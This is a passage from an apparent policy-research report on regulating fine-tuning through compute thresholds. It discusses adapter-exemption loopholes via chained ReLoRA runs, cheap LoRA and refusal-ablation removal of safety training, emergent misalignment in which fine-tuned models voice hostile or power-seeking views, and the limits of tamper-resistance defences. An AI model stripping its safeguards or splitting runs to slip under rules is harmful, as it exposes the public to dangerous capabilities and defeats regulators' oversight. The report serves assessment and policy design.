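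This result undermines any exemption based on the form of the trained parameters, because such a model consists almost entirely of pairs of low-rank matrices, yet they adapt no earlier model. It also makes full rank a poor legal dividing line, since a quarter of full rank was enough to match ordinary training.

### Memory saved and arithmetic saved

Most of these methods save far more memory than arithmetic. GaLore saves no arithmetic, because it computes the full gradient and so needs the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token. Its projections add little to this. At rank 1,024, projecting the gradient into the low-rank space and back takes about 4,096 operations per weight per step, while training on one of Su and colleagues' batches of about a million tokens takes more than 6 million. Choosing a new projection matrix P adds more, though Zhao and colleagues put it below 10% of the total. In their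 tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, GaLore processed text 17% more slowly than 8-bit Adam.

ReLoRA skips the weight gradients for W during its low-rank phases, which can save up to a third of the arithmetic in those phases. The parallel method would save the same share per example, but smaller models need relatively large adapters, which reduce the saving. In Huh and colleagues' model, each adapter had about a quarter as many parameters as the matrices it adapted, so the count of 4N + 6P comes to 5.5 operations per weight instead of 6. The run also used 40% more examples, so it took about 28% more arithmetic in total than standard training.

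The table applies these methods to the example model's pretraining on 15 trillion tokens, with rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices. It assumes that each method would work at that size, which nobody has shown. The last column gives the compute that would still count if a rule exempted adapter training.

| Method | Total FLOP | FLOP counted under an adapter exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
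| GaLore | 6.3 × 10^24, plus the cost of choosing P | The same |
| ReLoRA, with full training for the first third | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| ReLoRA from random weights | 4.2 × 10^24 | None |
| Parallel adapters, with 40% more data | 5.9 × 10^24 | None |

Every one of these runs would exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP by at least a factor of four, but the last two would not count if the exemption applied.

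A compute threshold doesn't affect the methods quite equally. Merged adapters can save up to a third of the arithmetic, so a developer could use them to bring a run that would normally take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. But that is a small margin, and the developer would probably get a worse model.

The memory savings matter more under rules that depend on hardware. Zhao and colleagues showed that pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model can fit on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. But a run that fits on a card can still take too long to finish. Su and colleagues' run took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 1.7 years on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed. The example model's pretraining would take about 500 years on the same chip, even if the chip had enough memory.

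### Where one run ends

A compute threshold covers a ReLoRA run only if the rule adds up the cycles. Suppose the example developer used 512 equal cycles, each processing about 29 billion tokens and taking about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. If each merge ended one run and began another, the developer could report 512 modest adapter runs instead of one pretraining run of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The strict reading, which counts neither adapter training nor merging as training, would lead to the odder conclusion that, under the rule, nobody had trained a 70-billion-parameter model that began as random numbers.

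The published version of ReLoRA wouldn't quite fit an exemption for frozen weights. Lialin and colleagues trained the embeddings and normalisation layers directly throughout the run, so some original parameters changed at every step. A developer could try to avoid this, for instance by putting adapters on the embeddings too.

A rule that covers only merging would also leave a gap. The developer could keep every trained pair loaded beside the base, freeze the old pairs and train a new one. The sum would be the same as in ReLoRA, but nothing would be merged and the base file would still match its original hash. This would take much more memory and computation, since 32 pairs of rank 128 contain twice as many numbers as the 4,096-wide matrix they modify, and running them all would roughly triple the arithmetic for that matrix. The test should be whether a later adapter builds on an earlier one.

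A drafter who still wants an exemption for small runs could therefore write:

> Training an adapter is exempt only while its compute, plus that of every other adapter run the result builds on, stays below [a stated figure].

### A test for inspectors

To classify a run, an inspector can ask four questions about how the trained numbers came about.

| Question | Where to look | If the answer is yes |
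|---|---|---|
| Does the optimiser write to the model's existing weights? | Training code, and weight files saved during the run | Treat it as ordinary training, including GaLore and any warm start. |
| Is the model useless without the new matrices? | Switch them off and ask the model to complete some text | Treat it as pretraining, since there was no trained base to adapt. |
| Did an adapter train on top of an earlier one, whether merged or still loaded? | The order of saved files, and restarts in the logs | Add the compute of all the adapters in the chain. |
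| Do adapters from several machines end up in the same model? | Merging scripts and transfers between machines | Add the compute of all the machines. |

If all four answers are no, the run is a separate adapter run, and its own compute is the right figure. The example fine-tune is in this group, with 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA training is too, because they kept training the same small adapter even though they merged it at every step.

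The answer to the third question will be yes for some harmless work. A company that merges a new adapter into its customer-service model every month is building a chain, but twelve runs the size of the example would total only about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so adding them up would rarely matter. The answer is also yes for a ReLoRA pretraining run, whose total is more than 100,000 times larger.

The second question works only if the inspector can test the base as it was at the start of the run. After even a few ReLoRA cycles, the merged weights produce passable text with the current adapter switched off, and a developer could present them as an existing model. An inspector can compare the supposed base with the hashes of published models, or ask for the records of its training. The inspector can also check the saved files. ReLoRA users must save the altered base weights, as He and colleagues point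 out, which means a full-size weight file instead of a small adapter. Merging an adapter once for faster serving produces a file of the same size, so one such file is weak evidence, but a long series of them is a good reason to ask for the logs.

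## Measuring how much safety training a small fine-tune removes

A compute total doesn't show how a fine-tune changed a model's safeguards, so an assessor has to test the model. Assessors usually give it the same harmful requests before and after the fine-tune and compare the answers.

To first test the model without the fine-tune, the assessor can switch off the adapter if it is separate, but needs the base developer's weights if it has already been merged. The assessor should give both versions the same prompts under the same settings, without any external filter that could hide a difference between them.

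Testing a model before the fine-tune matters because some models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before it was modified and 0.90 afterwards, so most of its final score predated the fine-tune.

### What each measure misses

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Software can estimate it by searching the answers for stock apologies, but this misses refusals in unusual wording and counts gibberish as compliance. For one of the tests in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) had a person read all 886 answers from the fine-tuned model to avoid missing refusals.

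A quality score measures differences in answers that a refusal count leaves out. StrongREJECT, the test that Hossain and colleagues used, has an automatic judge that rates how far each answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. After they modified Llama 3 models, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher than the base versions because they wrote better answers, even though both refused about equally often.

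But a convincing answer can still be wrong. StrongREJECT also deals mostly with ordinary crime, so *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) adds 1,111 questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It multiplies a model's compliance rate on these questions by its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The product is only a rough estimate, because the model may comply most often on the topics it knows least about.

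The assessor must also check general ability, since careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request but can do very little. In one experiment by Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. They therefore accept a result only if the MMLU-Pro score drops by no more than a tenth. They found that when it dropped further, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following usually did too. This is weaker evidence about whether other abilities can get worse while the MMLU-Pro score holds steady.

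### How little training it takes

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B using one GPU and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. On their own test, the original model refused 95% of requests and the fine-tuned model refused 0.6%. Fine-tuning did not reduce the model's general ability. However, the comparison somewhat overstates how robust the original model was, because on another test a small change to the prompt lowered the refusal rates of the unmodified Llama 2 models to between 35 and 55%.

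Hossain and colleagues tested 21 newer models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings for each. Every model had at least one serious weakness. LoRA on harmful data reached an average score of 0.81 and full fine-tuning reached 0.82, so freezing the base weights offered almost no protection. They also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models, including Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as the example model.

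| Models | Training or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (Lermen and colleagues) | One GPU, under $200 | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6%; score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, went from 62% to 63% |
| 21 models up to 8 billion parameters (Hossain and colleagues) | Nine kinds of tampering, 40 trials each | Worst score above 0.74 for every model |
| Qwen3-32B (Hossain and colleagues) | LoRA on 64 examples, 30 trials | Score of 0.86 |
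| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Hossain and colleagues) | LoRA on 64 examples, 30 trials | Score of 0.93 |

The scores from 2026 are not refusal rates, so they can't be compared directly with those from 2023. The tests also don't cover the newest models, since Llama 3 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. But nothing suggests that safety training is harder to remove from newer models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, writes in general terms that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

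If each of the 64 examples is 500 tokens long, one pass through them on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 9 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the example run's 2.8 × 10^18. Ten passes in each of 30 trials would take about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, so the whole search, including failed trials, would use about as much compute as the example run.

Larger models don't seem to be harder to modify, and fine-tuning can expose more harmful capability in them. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and found that the gap in their combined measure before and after fine-tuning was wider for larger models.

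Removing refusals may not require training. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested refusal ablation, a direct edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusing. It needs less computation than fine-tuning, and in their tests it did less harm to the quality of ordinary answers. Because the edit doesn't involve running an optimiser, a weight-update definition that requires optimisation might not cover it.

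### Loss from harmless data

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary work can weaken its refusals by accident. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, where higher scores are worse, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage a typical company would do, because the researchers searched for the most damaging settings even with harmless data. A company chooses settings that work well for its own task, and might never come near the most damaging ones.

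*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in dense models. A developer could easily miss an effect of that size without testing the model before and after fine-tuning, and has no particular reason to run such a test.

### Misbehaviour that a refusal test does not catch

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then expressed hostile or power-seeking views in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a single rank-1 adapter. For scale, a rank-1 adapter on one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of the example model would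 have 16,384 numbers.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, re-ran that experiment with risky financial advice as the training data. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and used a judge model to find answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned. The misbehaviour appeared again, but StrongREJECT gave no strong signal on their models because the fine-tune had barely changed how they handled openly harmful requests. An assessor who tested only refusals could miss this misalignment.

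The effect is less stable than the early reports suggested. Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good advice cured the model and that bad advice could not then corrupt it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent immunity disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code for 12 open-weight models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, twice each. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs. Llama 3.1 70B, which is about the size of the model in the example, did so in one of its two runs. They also point out that the roughly 20% rate of misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o study came from eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

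Low-rank fine-tuning can cause more misalignment than training all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and found that 10.4% of its answers were misaligned at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They argue that a large update has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill by itself, while a small one relies on a "bad character" that the model already contains. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, so training all the weights does not reliably prevent misalignment.

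*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested ranks from 2 to 512 and reports that misalignment peaked at about 50, not at the lowest rank. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) describes misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA on just one layer. Nobody has a reliable rule that links rank to this kind of damage, but a small adapter is clearly enough to cause it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) puts the time for a run of this type at 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre chip.

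### Adapters that add safety training

LoRA fine-tuning can also strengthen a model's refusals. For *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 attempts to trick a model, each paired with a safe reply. They then measured how often new tricks succeeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA reduced the success rate from 40% to 8% and lowered the model's mathematics score only from 71% to 70%. Full fine-tuning on the same data stopped nearly all the tricks but lowered the mathematics score to 60%. On Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning made the model refuse so much that its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 9%, while the LoRA version scored 53%.

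Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank-1 LoRA was enough to make reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as fully fine-tuned ones, while keeping most of their skill at mathematics, science and coding. Very small updates seem able to increase or reduce refusals.

Assessors should also test harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes LoRA training on about 700 refusal examples for each of 30 combinations of model and subject. The trained models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts, but also 18.6 to 99.2% of harmless ones. These results seem to conflict with those of Mou and colleagues, possibly because they tested general ability mainly with knowledge, mathematics and coding questions, which do not resemble dangerous requests. Xue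 and Mirzasoleiman also report that their recipe did not work well on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the benefit may depend on which ability the developer wants to preserve.

### Defences, and how recent tests rate them

Some defences correct the adapter after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between a developer's chat model and the base model it came from:

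V = W(chat) − W(base)

The method treats V as the change safety training made to each matrix. It computes C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ measures the overall size of V, and compares each LoRA update BA with its projection, CBA. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, the method replaces BA with CBA. CBA still has a rank of at most r, so it remains an ordinary adapter.

After training on 100 harmful examples, a Llama 2 7B chat model with this correction scored 1.06 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (safest) to 5, close to the original model's score. The correction altered about 11% of the layers in that model and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B. It needs no extra data and almost no computation. A company that hosts fine-tuning for customers could apply it, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants the refusals gone will leave it out.

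Open-weight models need protection built into the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to provide this, for example by simulating attacks during training so that later fine-tuning has less effect. Hossain and colleagues tested a published Llama 3 8B model trained with one such method, TAR. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, against 45% for the undefended model, and only 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Part of the apparent resistance may therefore come from a general loss of capability.

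They also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both instruction-tuned models. The defences did better in a deliberately weak test with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful, where a tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong LoRA attack, every version they tuned this way still scored at least 0.82.

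It therefore matters how much fine-tuning a defence has been tested against. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while independent testers found that the best withstood several hundred. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and reports that the resulting models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. But filtering protects against the recovery of particular knowledge, and an adapter could still remove the model's refusals on every other subject.

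### What the size of a run predicts

Within a single set-up, longer training can do more damage. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout each run of about 40 steps and found that broad misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. In one of the runs on DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the last safe copy was saved at step 8.

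Across different models and datasets, the size of a fine-tune predicts very little about its effect on safety. Training on Mou and colleagues' 4,000 safety examples adds safeguards, while training on the 64 harmful examples removes them. If all the examples were the same length, the safety run would take about 60 times as much compute per pass on the example model. Rank is no better a guide, since rank-1 adapters have made models safer in some cases and broadly misaligned in others.

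For a run of 10 million tokens, an assessor should therefore assume that the refusals could be gone and check. To do this, the original and adapted models could each answer 783 harmful requests, the number in Lermen and colleagues' main test. At 500 tokens per answer, this would take about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP, only 4% of the compute of the example run, not counting the judge. For a fine-tune on 64 examples, though, the test would take about twelve times as much compute as one pass of the training.

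## Measuring what dangerous skill a fine-tune can add

Removing refusals gives people access to any dangerous ability a model already has. A fine-tune can also increase that ability, and a refusal test can't measure the increase. An assessor needs to measure the model's fine-tuned capability ceiling, the most dangerous capability it reaches when someone fine-tunes it within a stated budget. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

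### Revealing, adding and specialising

When a model scores higher on dangerous tasks after fine-tuning, the training may only have revealed a skill that the base model already had. Refusals may have hidden the skill, or the model may have answered in a form that the test scored badly. Fine-tuning may instead have added knowledge from the training data that the base model lacked. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can also turn a general model into a specialist that solves such tasks more reliably or combines steps and tools better.

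A fine-tune can reveal a skill with very little data, but adding knowledge takes a source that contains it, and training a specialist takes many practice tasks with answers that software can check.

An assessor can separate the effects by making several versions of the model and comparing them in pairs. Both versions in a pair get the same tools and number of attempts unless stated otherwise.

| Comparison | What a gain suggests |
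|---|---|
| Original model, then a version without refusals | Refusals were hiding the skill. |
| Version without refusals, then the same version fine-tuned on harmless data of a similar kind | Training drew out existing skill or taught the form of the task. |
| Version trained on harmless data, then one trained on a similar amount of data about the dangerous subject | The subject data added knowledge. |
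| Version without refusals with many attempts per task, then the specialist with one | Tasks that only the specialist solves point to new skill. If the other version solves them eventually, training mainly made it more reliable. |

The model has to have the same tools in tests before and after fine-tuning, because tools can supply information the weights lack. *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, reports that models pretrained without dangerous biological text could still use such information when a prompt contained it.

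The measured gain in skill also depends on how answers are graded. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic graders would notice mistakes planted in good technical answers. A grader that counted expected technical terms caught 10.5% of the mistakes, while one that compared answers part by part caught 50.9%. The term-counting grader agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 75% of the time, hardly more than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer. With a grader like that, a fine-tune that only taught a model to write at length in the right vocabulary could look like a gain in dangerous skill.

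### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tune

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

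The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. For biology, they added further reinforcement learning on biology questions and using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 practice challenges from hacking contests. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with human experts.

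Scores on many of the biology tests rose substantially. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored about zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

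Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. Most of the gain therefore came from access to knowledge already in the model or on the web, though the training also added some skill. They had expected only targeted improvements, since gpt-oss had gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release.

Cybersecurity is the clearest case of a fine-tune that added little. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level contest problems, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks that require a long chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints from the testers. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden skill, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving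 up on a promising approach. Supervised training and other ways of drawing out more skill added no more than four percentage points.

OpenAI's test for release was whether the fine-tuned model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

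The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes that conclusion more cautious. But they may have underestimated how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They also warn that a series of releases could each add little and still reach a dangerous level together. The result therefore applies to one model compared with the alternatives of August 2025, and a stronger base model would need a new test.

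### Practice, prompts and repeated attempts

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, got a much larger gain in cybersecurity with much less compute. They started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that, with one attempt at each problem, solved 58% of a set of contest problems for high-school students. They raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, using eight hours on one H100 chip.

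But the biggest gain came from having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, which changes no weights. It was also measured by comparing one attempt by the original system with repeated attempts by the improved one, so part of it comes from the extra attempts. An attacker might not get that benefit on a live system that locks an account after a few failures. The problems were also easier than the professional ones OpenAI used. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to from their headline figures.

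Fine-tuning did help in one experiment, in which Wei, Stroebl and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful solutions to practice problems. After five passes through these solutions, the model did better than the original on new problems, with either one attempt or several. After ten passes, it did better on the practice problems with one attempt, but its solutions were less varied and its score with many attempts fell. By the last comparison in the table above, the longer training made the model more consistent at what it could already do but narrowed the range of problems it could eventually solve.

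The 33 solutions came from the model itself, so they contained no outside knowledge. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly builds on what a model can already produce. A specialist can still be more dangerous than its base model, because an attack that works most of the time is more useful than one that works once in fifty attempts.

### Restoring knowledge that a developer left out

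Biological sequence models offer a better test of whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, because some developers exclude viral sequences from the pretraining data. These models learn from proteins or DNA much as language models learn from text, and they can predict missing parts of a sequence or estimate a mutation's effect.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, so they could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them, especially the largest models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. The researchers then fully fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data.

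The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences after 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which cost $47 to $79. It matched it at predicting mutation effects after 4.8 to 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP. The researchers later gave both models the same further training, and the models' scores on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

They also tested whether fine-tuning reveals skill the filtered model already has or adds new skill. They fine-tuned the model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. However, the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of measurements, the non-viral data closed only 33% of the gap. Fine-tuning could therefore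 recover some of the missing performance without any viral data, but the rest depended on knowledge the model had never learned.

Two studies of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, found weaker effects. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another copy on 181 genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. On a test involving mutations in a virus that neither copy had seen, the control did no better than chance (0.5), the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing specialist program scored 0.8. The copy trained on human viruses had learned its training genomes well, but its advantage over the control in predicting 12 new ones was not statistically significant.

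Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) argue in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that some of Evo 2's ability to predict mutation effects was present before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100-hours raised the correlation between the model's predictions and measured effects from 0.034 to 0.164. They got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without changing the model's weights, by training a linear probe, a simple formula that computes predictions from a model's internal signals.

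The probe on Evo 2 learned from 5,600 labelled examples of its own, so its score alone doesn't prove that fine-tuning only revealed a hidden skill. The researchers also attached a probe to a Llama text model with no training on genetic sequences, and that probe scored about 0.10. Only the difference between the two scores, about a third of the Evo 2 probe's score, is good evidence of what Evo 2 had learned. An assessor who uses probes should always run this kind of control.

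Fine-tuning quickly improved predictions for close relatives of the viruses in the training data but did little for more distant ones, and in one case 2,000 training steps produced no significant improvement. Wei, Che and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and say the model's abilities are not readily exploitable. Maiwald and colleagues note that their tests measure prediction and that nobody has a way to convert such scores into a level of biological risk.

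### Whether an adapter could do the same

Most of this evidence does not come from LoRA. Maiwald and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues do not say which kind of fine-tuning they used, and neither Evo 2 study describes an adapter. The results show what fine-tuning can do, and an assessor has to judge separately whether a small adapter could do the same.

An adapter is almost certainly enough to reveal a skill, given how well adapters remove refusals. It is probably enough for reinforcement learning too, since very small adapters matched full fine-tuning in some mathematics experiments. It may not be enough to add knowledge, because the adapter has to store that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* describes language models of 6.9 billion parameters that resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the text their developers had filtered out. By the 2-bit rule, a rank-16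 adapter on a model of that size could hold only about a quarter of that much text, but the larger example adapter could hold all of it.

The example run, though, uses 10 million training tokens. Training the adapter on 30 times as many, 300 million, would take about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP, still only about 1/75,000 of the base model's pretraining compute.

### Harm in proportion to compute

Published figures allow only a partial check of the common claim that the harm from fine-tuning is far out of proportion to its FLOP, because most studies report compute in hours or dollars, or don't report it. The table's FLOP figures for studies that did not report them are estimates based on model size and number of tokens, or on chip time.

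| Study and base model | Pretraining FLOP | Fine-tuning compute | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10^24 (Scher and colleagues' estimate) | Not reported | Reinforcement learning; LoRA or full not stated | Higher biology scores, little change in cybersecurity |
| Kaunismaa and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | About 6 × 10^24 | Not stated with the result | Supervised; LoRA or full not stated with the result | About 40% of a gap recovered |
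| Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, Qwen 32B | Not reported | Up to 8 H100-hours, under 3 × 10^19 FLOP | Supervised, plus methods without training | Score up by more than 40% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | Up to 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | Full, for this estimate | Resistance to relearning filtered text |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 5.7 × 10^21 | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | Full | Withheld skill restored |
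| Black and colleagues, Evo 2 7B | Not reported | Not reported; four H100s | No adapter described | Partial recovery |
| Wei, Che and colleagues, Evo 2 7B | Not reported | 0.72 to 28.9 H100-hours, at most about 6 × 10^19 FLOP | No adapter described | Partial recovery |

Kaunismaa and colleagues found that fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap on hazardous-chemistry tasks between a Llama model without refusals and an unrestricted frontier model. The starting model already answered, so the gain did not come from removing refusals, but it isn't clear from the score alone how much of it was new knowledge.

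Maiwald and colleagues provide the best figures for the ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute. Their fine-tune restored the withheld skill with 0.25 to 0.42% of the compute used in pretraining. Most of that pretraining had nothing to do with viruses, since viral proteins were only 0.88% of the sequences in the unfiltered data. If they were of average length, the unfiltered model used about 5 × 10^19 FLOP to learn from them, and the fine-tune that replaced this part of pretraining used between a quarter and a half as much. The fine-tune also started from a model that had already learned a great deal about proteins.

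The ratio therefore depends on the purpose of the count. To explain where a dangerous ability came from, the count should include the base model, which supplies most of it. But to measure the barrier to an attacker, it should include only the fine-tune, because the developer of an open-weight model has already done the rest of the training. By that count, the claim is right, and the barrier can be very low. *Deep Ignorance* presents resistance to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning as strong, and it is strong compared with other defences for open-weight models, but Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing the same protection would cost less than $100.

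Adding the base model's compute to a fine-tune's total doesn't help identify dangerous runs. The example run then comes to 6.300003 × 10^24 FLOP whether its 10 million tokens teach customer service or something harmful.

More fine-tuning compute does not reliably produce more harm. At the rates Maiwald and colleagues use, $4 per H100-hour and 34% utilisation, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 6% of gpt-oss-120b's estimated training compute and more than 100,000 times the example run. Wallace and colleagues do not say how much of such a budget they used, but their cybersecurity training added almost nothing, while 33 solutions measurably improved a smaller model on easier problems. The control in Black and colleagues' study also supports this. Two copies of one base model received similar training on a similar number of genomes, but one did better than chance because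 of which genomes it was trained on.

The cost of computation may not be the main obstacle for an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing data, which is low for proteins because most of the data is public but could be high in other fields. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. The need for expertise may be shrinking. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that fine-tuning a biological model used to take time and computational biology experience, and that AI coding assistants are reducing how much of that experience a person needs.

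## Setting a threshold for fine-tuning runs

Legislators and treaty drafters have used three kinds of compute threshold that can apply to fine-tuning. A relative threshold is a share of the compute used to train the base model. An absolute threshold is a fixed number of operations for the new run. A cumulative threshold applies to the total compute used for the base model and all later training. The example run, at 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, is far below the threshold under all three.

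### A third of the original model's compute

In the EU, a compute threshold helps determine whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

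For the example model, a third of the pretraining compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 750,000 times the compute of the adapter run. The counting convention hardly matters here, since the threshold is still 500,000 times the inflated 6ND figure for the run. The developer would have to train the adapter on about 7.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is half the pretraining data rather than a third, because LoRA needs only two-thirds as much compute per token.

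A modifier whose run exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification. They must document it, adopt a copyright policy for the data they used and publish a summary of that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

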